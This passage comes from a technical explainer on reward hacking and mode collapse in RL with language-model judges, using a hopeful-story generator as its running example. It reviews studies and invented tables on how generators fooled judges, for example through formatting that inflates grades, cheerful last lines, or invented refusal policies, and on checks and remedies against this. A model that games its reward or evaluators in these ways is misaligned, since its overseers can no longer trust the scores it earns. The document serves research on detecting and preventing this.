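The training reward can't separate the two, because it rises in both cases. Suppose a share *s* of the stories are truly hopeful, and the judge accepts all of those plus a share *f* of the rest. Then:

acceptance rate = s + (1 − s) · f

Suppose the share of good stories, s, starts at 40%, and the share of bad stories that the judge accepts, f, starts at 10%. If the judge accepts every good story, the acceptance rate is 46%. Training could lift that rate to about 95% either by raising s to 94% or by leaving s at 40% and raising f to 91%. f can rise even if the judge stays the same, because it depends on which bad stories the generator writes, and training favours the ones that pass.

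To tell overfitting from real improvement, the developer needs a *held-out judge*, meaning a judge or a wording of the question that gave no reward during training, and preferably also a check that involves no language model. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the same judge grades them, because a trick that works on the training prompts will often work on new ones.

### Four checks

| Check | What it changes | Likely explanation if the gain disappears |
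|---|---|---|
| Same judge, reworded question | Only the wording | The generator exploited the wording |
| Another judge, same question | Only the judge | The generator exploited flaws of the training judge |
| Judge from another model family, asked which story is better, with no mention of hope | The judge and the criterion | Judges share a flaw when they answer this question, or the question leaves out something important |
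| Fixed rule or human readers | No language model involved | The intended attribute did not improve |

Judges differ in strictness, so a developer should also run each check on the base model and compare the gains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies rewards built from many yes-or-no criteria, uses a version of the second check. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts, but they do not interpret the size of the gap.

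The numbers in the next table are invented. A developer trains four generators, A to D, until the training judge accepts 95% of their stories, then checks 200 stories from each.

| Invented results | Base model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge: "Is this story hopeful?" | 40% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Training judge: "Does this story give the reader reason to expect that things will improve?" | 38% | 90% | 44% | 91% | 92% |
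| Second judge: "Is this story hopeful?" | 35% | 88% | 85% | 39% | 89% |
| Third judge prefers the story to the base model's | – | 55% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Human readers find the story hopeful | 36% | 84% | 41% | 33% | 38% |

Human readers confirm only A's improvement, and the other rows suggest what went wrong with B, C and D. B loses nearly all its gain when the question is reworded but keeps it with a second judge, so it probably exploits the wording, perhaps by repeating the word "hope" in its stories. C keeps its gain under both wordings but loses it with the second judge, which suggests that it exploits a weakness specific to the training judge. D does well with every judge asked about hope, but loses four out of five comparisons when the question doesn't mention hope. Its stories might be bleak until a cheerful last line, which several models accept as hope but treat as a clumsy ending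 when they compare whole stories.

The third check is hard to interpret alone, because a generator could write truly hopeful stories that are also duller than the base model's. In a sample of 200, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so B's 44% is not clearly better than the base model's 38%. Real generators will often combine several faults, and their results will be harder to tell apart than these.

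### A rise in accuracy that came from formatting

The factual-questions run in *When the Judge Gets Played* shows what a simple rule can reveal. The source is a blog post by the researcher Jinyan Su about an accident in her own experiments, not a controlled study. GPT-4o compared the generator's answers with reference answers from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and its verdict was the reward. GPT-4o also graded the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that played no part in training. On 150 of those questions at the end of training, the results were:

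| Generator | GPT-4o marked correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B trained only on HotpotQA | 4.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 answers from the second generator, about 40 of which did not contain the reference. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but its table shows it is a share of all 150. Among the accepted answers, the share was about 15%. The post also doesn't explain why the training curve reached about 95% while this sample gave 31.3%.

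Su's string matching counted an answer as a match if it contained the reference or its significant words, so it could accept a wrong answer that mentioned those words or reject a right answer that used different ones. For the untrained generator, it matched 12 answers and GPT-4o accepted 8. Errors of that size can't explain a gap of 37 answers. The trained generator also wrote much longer answers, which should have made accidental matches more common.

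Random grading errors don't explain the gap either. Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times, and it accepted between 32% and 34% of them each time. Regrading can reveal an erratic judge, but it won't detect a flaw that is consistent across runs.

To find the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to the answers without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained generator's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and other generators that hadn't hacked the reward gained about as much. This suggests that the layout itself raises GPT-4o's grades. However, Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference, so the rewriting may have introduced some correct facts. Using a stronger model as the rewriter raised the score to 20.0%, which fits either explanation.

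Su also argues that the hacked generator had little left to gain from better formatting. Its SimpleQA score barely moved with the stronger rewriter, but it rose by 10 points with GPT-4o, nearly as much as the other generators' scores.

None of these tests used a judge from another family or a reworded question. Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which had worked examples, with a five-line prompt that asks whether two answers mean the same thing, and saw no more hacking. But she also changed the sampling temperature, and only one of the 16 original runs had shown hacking. At that rate, the chance of seeing no hacking in twenty new runs is more than a quarter. Grading the old hacked answers with the new prompt would have tested the wording more directly.

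### Judge errors and badly designed rubrics

A generator can score well because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criterion requires too little. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on them. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the rest used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but gave no reward.

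To measure judge error, the panel applied the same criteria to the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

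The share of new acceptances that are undeserved can rise even if exploitation isn't growing. Once a generator has made most of the real improvements available to it, fewer new acceptances are deserved, so the judge's ordinary mistakes account for more of them. But a separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, supports the researchers' reading. The generator trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

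To measure rubric error, the same three models compared trained and untrained answers with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, they mostly preferred the trained answers when they had the rubric and the untrained ones when they didn't. The judges were the same in both cases, so a weakness of one judge can't explain the reversal. Without the rubric, they rated the trained answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

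The strong judge still reduced the decline in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. These results come from one training run per setting, so some of the difference could be chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the generator's own prompt, sample ten answers, and compute how probable the generator finds those answers with and without the rubric:

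gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Both averages are per token. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the generator learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward was still rising after the panel's score had peaked, so it gave no signal to stop training.

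For hopeful stories, the developer could add "make the story hopeful" to the generator's prompt and measure the same gap. But this tests the generator against its own interpretation of "hopeful". If it interprets the word to mean a happy ending, the gap can close while the stories get worse.

Sometimes the checks show no sign of overfitting. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries, using a reward that combined search results with a judge's rubric scores. Compared with training on search results alone, adding the rubric raised the share of questions with an answer among the top three results from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%. Two judges from different families, neither of which saw the rubric, then rated answers based on the retrieved passages. Their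 average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small and no human readers rated the answers, but both judges' ratings rose at all three rubric weights and both search depths tested.

### When two judges disagree

Two judges can give similar scores before training but different scores to what the generator learns to produce. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of everyday conversations. Another copy of the same model scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for similarity to the real reply and coverage of its information. The researchers chose this judge partly because its scores on 100 samples correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training.

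The reward rose to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the generator reasoned before replying. Two people then compared 100 of each generator's replies with the real human ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained generator won 36.5% of the comparisons, and the two trained with the judge won none. The trained generators had learned to write long, overly agreeable replies, to repeat earlier lines, and to offer several possible replies in brackets. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, others appeared.

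Gandhi and colleagues report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that they worked partly because of weaknesses in the small judge. The paper gives no figures, so the drop could be anything from slight to complete. The generators also assigned much lower probability to the real replies than before training. A collapsed generator would do the same even if its few replies were good, so this alone doesn't prove hacking, and the human comparisons are stronger evidence.

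Disagreement between judges can also count as a failure in itself. In *When RLHF Fails* (2026), Abahana compares successive versions of generators about the size of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on preferences and two outside judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Both judges rate helpfulness from 1 to 10 with the same prompt. Abahana counts a change as reward hacking if the reward rises while the Claude judge's score falls, and as "evaluator gaming" if the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, whatever happens to the reward.

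By this definition, evaluator gaming occurred in 14 of 31 comparisons of average scores, but in 75 of 1,920 comparisons on individual prompts. When Abahana ignored changes of up to 0.1 points, only one of the 14 disagreements between averages remained, while all 75 on individual prompts did. The name "evaluator gaming" is also misleading, because neither judge gave any reward, and some generators that had no reward training showed the same disagreement.

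Averages can hide failures on individual prompts, as Abahana stresses, but individual scores are noisy. In his "aggressive" setting, which had no KL penalty and no penalty for the reward model's uncertainty, he classified 37 of 256 changes on individual prompts as reward hacking because the reward rose while the judge's score fell. Both scores rose in another 26, both fell in 27, and the reward fell while the judge's score rose in 30. These four counts are similar, roughly as one would expect if the two scores moved independently. Without repeated grading or human ratings, the 37 cases are weak evidence of hacking, and disagreement between the scores is mainly useful for choosing which outputs a person should read.

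### Reading the training logs

A developer can also look for hacking without grading the outputs again. Wang and colleagues built an agent, based on a Qwen language model, that reads a training log of each step's prompts, outputs and scores, along with the rubrics. It can't see the clean score or the bonus from the judge's built-in preference. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what has changed, measures how common that feature is among high-scoring outputs, and searches the steps in between for the point where it spread.

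The researchers tested the agent on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred. For comparison, a simpler monitor used the same language model to examine three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time:

| Task and built-in preference | Actual onset | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, tone | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Medical questions, words | 91 | 86 | missed |
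| Instruction following, words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instruction following, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent found hacking in all six runs and estimated its onset with an average error of 20 steps. Most of that error comes from the format run, where the feature spread so gradually that the onset could reasonably lie anywhere between steps 301 and 443. The simple monitor missed the hacking in three runs, and giving it the scores did not help. A polite closing line looks harmless in any single answer, so the change is visible only when someone compares answers from different stages of training. Each use of the agent cost about five US cents.

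All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also sometimes named the wrong cause, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. It mistook the tone preference for padding with comments about the answer, and a second version of the agent attributed one of the self-praise runs to a formatting template. In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent compared only the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

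The agent can show that a feature became more common as the reward rose, but not that the feature is undesirable. If a generator learned to give its characters believable reasons for hope, that feature would also become more common in high-scoring stories, and someone would still have to decide whether it was an improvement.

### Weaknesses that every judge shares

If a bad story has a 20% chance of fooling each of three judges, and their mistakes are independent, it fools all three less than 1% of the time. If the judges have the same flaw, it fools all three 20% of the time, and adding a fourth judge with that flaw does not lower that rate. The generator trained by Liu and colleagues, which justified its refusals with invented policies, fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, neither of which had supplied its reward.

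Judges of different quality can make the same kinds of mistake. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study, the weak judge wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Often a judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. A judge asked for hope that survives hardship might likewise accept a story with hope but no hardship. The researchers acknowledge that their three-member panel may share weaknesses with the training judges. If all three members also made this mistake, the researchers' measure would count the acceptance as correct.

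Judges can also differ greatly on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on the harder half of disputed rubric items, where the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When an exploit fools every judge, a person may still notice it if it recurs, as Liu and colleagues did with the invented policies. A diversity measure or log-reading agent might also flag the repetition. If the generator words its exploit differently in every story, these methods are much less likely to detect it, and the developer has to rely on people who assess the intended attribute directly.

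Human readers can share the judge's weakness. If they get only the question "Is this story hopeful?", they may accept the same cheerful picnic story that the judge did, so they need a description of what the developer wanted. They also read few stories. If an exploit affects 2% of a generator's stories, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 36% of the time.

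## What reduces reward hacking and collapse?

Changes to the judge or the question mostly address reward hacking, while changes to the training objective mostly address mode collapse. A perfect judge would still accept the orchard story for every prompt, so better judging alone would not prevent collapse. A bonus for variety would not prevent hacking, because it would still reward bleak stories with differently worded cheerful last lines.

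### Training the judge on bad answers

Zhao and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by adding bad answers to its training data. They started with the 160,000 graded answers used to train the judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, drew 20,000 at random, and had GPT-4o-mini solve those problems again step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which is usually a statement of what to find, with no work toward the answer, and labelled it NO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples, calling the results Master Reward Models.

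The new judges, which are still given a reference answer, accepted almost none of the ten empty replies from the earlier tests, even though the added data contained none of those replies. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.90). It also almost always rejected lone punctuation marks, although the added examples were all sentences, which suggests that it learned more than a list of phrases.

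Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which had already brought the average false-positive rate down to about 1%. The extra 20,000 mainly lowered the rate in specific cases where it was still well above that average. On open-domain questions, acceptance of "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. The larger judge still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of those questions.

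A developer could train the judge of hopeful stories in the same way, by adding a cheerful last line to several thousand bleak stories and labelling them "no". This takes little effort, but it covers only tricks that resemble the ones in the data, and the generator often switches to another exploit when one is blocked. Ten fixed replies also can't show what a generator would find during a long training run.

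### Replacing one question with several

One option is to split "Is this story hopeful?" into a checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found in its medical experiments that how the verdicts were combined mattered more than the split itself. Adding them up raised coverage of the checklist, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a sum, an easy criterion can add as much to the score as a hard one, so the generator can make up for a missing emergency referral with reminders to rest and drink water.

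The researchers could see this incentive before training anything. They edited the untrained generator's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how three versions of the reward changed, in points:

| Edit to the answer | Verdicts added up | Criteria grouped, original wording | Criteria grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
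| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point, so under the sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward no more than rewording could. A developer could run a similar check on a story judge in an afternoon by adding a cheerful last line or a few uses of the word "hope" to bleak stories and measuring how much the probability of a yes rises.

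The last column shows the paper's proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, for example that the stage fails if the answer delays urgent care. During training, the judge gives each group one yes-or-no verdict, which is yes only if every criterion in the group holds and the failure clause does not apply.

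The way criteria are combined affects which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a developer splits hope into three criteria, and the generator's stories meet them independently with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If the reward is the average of the three, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward. If a story must meet all three to earn a reward of 1, the expected reward is the product of the probabilities, 0.054. Raising the lowest probability from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 0.027, while raising the highest from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.006.

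The stricter rule also has drawbacks. At a pass rate of 5.4%, about 64% of groups of eight stories would contain no accepted story and would give GRPO no training signal. In the remaining groups, a rare exploit that passes would receive a very large advantage, as it does on hard prompts generally.

In medicine, protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness to 36.8 for a generator with 4 billion parameters, and from 29.5 to 45.8 for one with 8 billion. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them reached 34.9 for the smaller generator, so most of the gain came from grouping. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between random seeds. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one score worked just as well in medicine. But in science, protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler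 methods.

None of these versions brought medical appropriateness back to the untrained level. The generator still gained by satisfying more groups, and its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, with no reward training, scored much higher on medical appropriateness, at 66.3, but lowered accuracy on a separate science test by about five points.

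The medical results may overstate the danger for stories. On writing tasks, adding up the verdicts *raised* appropriateness by 16 points, and two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained generator's texts almost every time. The researchers can't explain this, but suggest that a writing generator may work new material into the text instead of appending it. Stories are probably more like those tasks than like medical advice, though a checklist about hope could still reward a story that merely mentions hope.

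### Adding a question about a known fault

A developer can add a question about a fault that the existing reward misses, instead of splitting the original question. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, after training the image generator Janus-Pro with several common rewards. Some rewards measured human preference, and others measured how well an image matched its prompt. Whichever reward they used, the trained generators produced duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

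ArtifactReward is itself a single-question reward. It is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "no" relative to "yes" when given an image and a question, originally "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure then refined the wording on about 200 labelled images. Each round collected images that the model had misclassified, drafted new instructions based on those mistakes, and kept the ones that best separated good images from flawed ones. One resulting prompt mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

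Hong and colleagues tested this judge on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image. It scored the clean image higher about 80% of the time, compared with 39% to 68% for eight existing rewards. If they also used some of these images to refine the wording, 80% is probably too high.

Adding ArtifactReward raised GPT-4o's realism ratings in all five reward combinations tested with the smaller Janus-Pro model, by 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Aesthetic ratings fell in the three combinations that included a reward for human preference and rose in the other two. This may be because the preference reward favours very saturated colours, which ArtifactReward discourages.

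The experiment shows that a single yes-or-no question can reduce a specific fault, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the improved wording. The question works only alongside another reward, since a picture of a blank wall has no artifacts and would pass. Both benchmarks score pictures one at a time, so they can't show whether the added question affected variety.

### Rotating the wording

A developer worried that the generator will exploit the question's wording could prepare ten paraphrases of the question and use a different one for each group of stories. An exploit that works under only one wording would then pass a tenth of the time. If honest stories pass 40% of the time, training would suppress the exploit. But on a hard prompt where only 5% of honest stories pass, the exploit would still have an advantage. Rotating the paraphrases also can't help against a blind spot or a reading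 of "hopeful" that all ten share.

The judge should answer the same wording of the question for all eight stories in a group. Otherwise some stories will get a yes only because their wording was easier to satisfy, and GRPO will reinforce them as if they were better. Averaging the answers to all ten wordings also avoids this problem, but takes ten times as many calls to the judge.

The benefit of rotating the wording of a single question remains an untested prediction, since the nearest precedents vary which criteria apply rather than how one question is worded. *Constitutional AI* drew from sixteen principles, and its over-trained assistants still developed stock reassurances. *Rubric Dropout* omits criteria at random during training to reduce hacking.

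### Several judges

Averaging two judges doesn't necessarily produce a better reward than using the stronger one alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a different team from the one that studied reasoning judges, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions. Each judge read a whole rubric and rated the answer. The untrained generator scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained ones scored as follows:

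| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

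The best result comes from RaRE, a method that weights judges by confidence and drops disputed answers. It calculates the mean and variance of each judge's rating from the probabilities the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, then gives the judge a weight of 1/(1 + variance). A judge that puts 90% on 4 and 10% on 5 has a mean of 4.1 and a weight of about 0.92. One that is evenly split between 1 and 5 has a mean of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Their weighted average is about 3.9, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

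If the two ratings differ by more than a threshold (1.2 points in the medical runs), RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average for its group. The answer then has an advantage of zero and doesn't affect the update, so an exploit that fools only one judge is neither rewarded nor penalized. The threshold removed about 5% of answers in training runs with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair.

Liu and colleagues call dropping disputed answers the most effective part, but their results are less clear. When they took a plain average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and dropped disputed answers, the score was 0.295, well below either judge alone. Weighting by confidence without dropping anything also did slightly worse than either judge, so for this pair only the combination of weighting and dropping worked.

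The results also seem to vary a lot between training runs. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314. Dropping 5% of answers raised this to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do so much harm, so chance differences between runs may explain part of both changes. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of prompts but not the random seed. On a science test with five seeds, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

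GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, which could have favoured RaRE. RaRE still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers.

Confidence weighting would have much less effect with a yes-or-no question, because the variance of a yes-or-no verdict never exceeds 0.25, so every judge would have a weight between 0.8 and 1. Dropping disputed stories is easy to apply to a yes-or-no question, but the researchers point out that the dissenting judge may be the one that has detected a real problem. Neither step increases variety, since two judges can both rate every copy of the orchard story as hopeful.

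### Restraining only the suspicious outputs

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses disagreement between scorers, but to decide which outputs receive the KL penalty. A uniform penalty slows useful changes as well as harmful ones, so GARDO penalises only the outputs whose reward looks suspiciously high, roughly 10% of each batch.

The method finds them by comparing how an image ranks within its batch under different scorers. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on two other scorers. Its suspicion score is its training rank minus the average of the other two, or 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The other two scorers don't contribute to the reward. GARDO also resets the reference model to a recent copy of the generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold or enough steps have passed, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back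 to where it started.

The rest of the method rewards variety. For each image, it measures the distance to the most similar other image in the group and multiplies the advantage by that distance, but only if the advantage is positive.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on two rewards. One checked whether the picture contained the requested text, and the other used object detection to check counts, colours and positions. Neither was a yes-or-no judge. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, measured quality:

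| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | Object accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| The same, with an ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
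| GARDO without the variety step | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept nearly all of the reward gained by unrestrained training and avoided most of the damage, but its HPSv3 score on the object task was still below the untrained generator's. The ordinary penalty protected quality better on both tasks but produced a lower reward after the same number of steps. So GARDO's main advantage is faster learning for a given amount of damage. Extending training on the text task from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 to 9.51 and diversity to 21.0. This may be because repeated resets let the generator drift further from its starting point.

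These runs also tested the suspected harm from dividing by the group's standard deviation, and removing the division helped only slightly.

GARDO's results on two of the paper's "unseen" scorers are weaker evidence, because the same two models identified the suspicious images during training. The diversity score is also weaker evidence, because GARDO directly rewards distance between images. A developer of a text generator could copy the method with two extra judges that need little compute, but those judges would have to detect exploits that the training judge misses.

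### Rewarding novelty

Developers can add a novelty bonus to the reward or multiply the reward by a novelty score. In 2023, Casper and colleagues added a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the batch. An added bonus still works when all eight stories get a yes, because it gives them different rewards. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when the bonus is the only difference, even a tiny one produces full-sized advantages. The generator may then favor strange wording until some stories start to fail.

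If the novelty bonus is large, the generator can get a high reward without a yes. Suppose a yes from the judge adds 1 to the reward and the bonus adds up to 1.5. A page of random words could then score higher than an accepted story that resembles its neighbours.

GARDO avoids this by multiplying each accepted story's advantage by its distance from its nearest neighbour. If six of eight stories in a group pass, each accepted story starts with an advantage of 0.58. One at a distance of 0.6 keeps about 0.35, while a near-copy at a distance of 0.02 keeps only 0.01. A rejected story gains nothing by being unusual, because GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged.

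Multiplication has no effect when every story in a group passes, because all the advantages are zero. If each story passes independently 95% of the time, all the stories pass in about 66% of groups of eight. A binary reward could therefore disable the variety step late in training, when collapse is most likely. The image rewards were on a graded scale, so they seldom tied.

In either form, the generator learns to satisfy the distance measure. If that measure depends mainly on subject matter, the generator can change the setting from the orchard to a harbour and keep the same plot. Novelty also doesn't protect against a judge's mistakes, as the bleak stories with varied endings show.

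### Paying more for rare outcomes

Sinha and colleagues try to remove the feedback loop that makes common outcomes more common. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group:

scaled reward = reward / share of the group with the same outcome

Suppose a group contains five orchard stories, two harbour stories and one rejected story. Ordinary GRPO gives all seven accepted stories an advantage of about +0.38. With the scaling, each orchard story gets a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and each harbour story gets 1/(2/8) = 4. The group mean is 2, so the advantages become −0.32 for an orchard story, +1.58 for a harbour story and −1.58 for the rejected one. Training therefore discourages orchard stories, even though the judge accepted them, until the two kinds are equally common.

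In theory, this scaling makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. The filtered model keeps the base model's preferences, so a developer who considers those preferences too narrow may prefer the scaling.

The researchers tested the method on grids with several equally good destinations, where they knew the ideal distribution. It reduced the distance to that distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on a two-dimensional grid, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 on a four-dimensional grid. They also report less collapse on reasoning and molecule-design tasks, with performance at least as good as ordinary GRPO's.

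Stories don't come with outcome labels. If the program treats every distinct text as its own outcome, eight different stories each have a share of one eighth. This multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. So someone has to decide which texts count as the same story, and the generator can exploit that decision as well.

The method can also make an unreliable judge more harmful. Suppose two kinds of hopeful story each pass 95% of the time and twenty kinds of bleak story each pass 5% of the time. If each kind's share of the output became proportional to its average reward, more than a third of the generator's stories would be bleak, whereas ordinary reward training would nearly eliminate them.

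### Matching a target distribution

Other methods specify how the generator should spread its probability over good outputs. Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), from *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), does this within each GRPO group. It gives each output a target share that grows exponentially with its reward, so equally rewarded outputs have equal targets. It then estimates the generator's current share for each output from the output's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to GRPO's usual loss as an extra term.

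For example, suppose a group contains eight accepted stories, four conventional ones each averaging a log-probability of −0.3 per token and four unusual ones each averaging −1.1. The target share is 0.125 for each story. The generator's shares are about 0.17 for a conventional story and 0.08 for an unusual one, so the extra loss makes the unusual ones more probable. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from this group because all eight stories receive the same reward.

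The method can only preserve variety already present in the group. If all eight stories are identical, both sets of shares are 0.125 and the extra loss is zero, so it does not help a generator that has completely collapsed on a prompt to recover. If seven stories are about orchards and one is about a harbour, the target still gives seven eighths of the total share to orchards.

Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, where a program could check every solution. Their main score, which measures how close solutions come to a strong reference solution, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO on problems given as text, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. The researchers attribute this to continued exploration, which is plausible, but the score measures quality, not variety. The tests also did not involve a judge that the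 generator could fool.

Kruszewski and colleagues chose the filtered model as their target. Dymetman explains that this causes a technical problem, because reverse KL divergence is infinite if the generator can produce any output that the target rules out. The filtered model rules out every rejected output, while an ordinary language model gives every output some probability. The divergence is therefore infinite for both good and bad generators and can't be used to compare them.

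Forward KL divergence doesn't have this problem. Writing p\* for the filtered model and q for the generator, it is

KL(p\* ‖ q) = constant − average of log q(y) over outputs y from p\*

Minimising it means training the generator to make the filtered model's outputs as probable as possible. In the simplest version, a developer samples stories from the base model, keeps those that get a yes, and fine-tunes the generator to imitate them. Common kinds of hopeful story then appear often in the training data and rare kinds occasionally, so training encourages the generator to keep producing both.

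This can take a lot of computation, since a judge that accepts 1% of the base model's stories means generating about a hundred stories for each usable one. The generator may also produce more rejected stories than one trained for reward alone. Kruszewski and colleagues can adjust the balance between avoiding rejected outputs and keeping the right mix of accepted ones, because their family of divergences lies between the forward and reverse versions. Dymetman describes their analysis as splitting the divergence into a penalty for rejected outputs and a penalty for departures from the right mix. The penalty for rejected outputs dominates near the reverse end, which fits the better single-attempt results of the proof-writing models trained there.

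A developer who keeps the ordinary KL-penalised objective can at least avoid a needlessly weak penalty. For a stable reward of 0 or 1, the β that gives a chosen acceptance rate at the optimum is

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A/(1 − A))]

where μ is the chosen rate and A is the share of the base model's outputs that the judge accepts. If A is 10%, raising the chosen rate from 90% to 99% lowers β from about 0.23 to 0.15. Dymetman recommends thinking in terms of the acceptance rate because β itself is hard to interpret.

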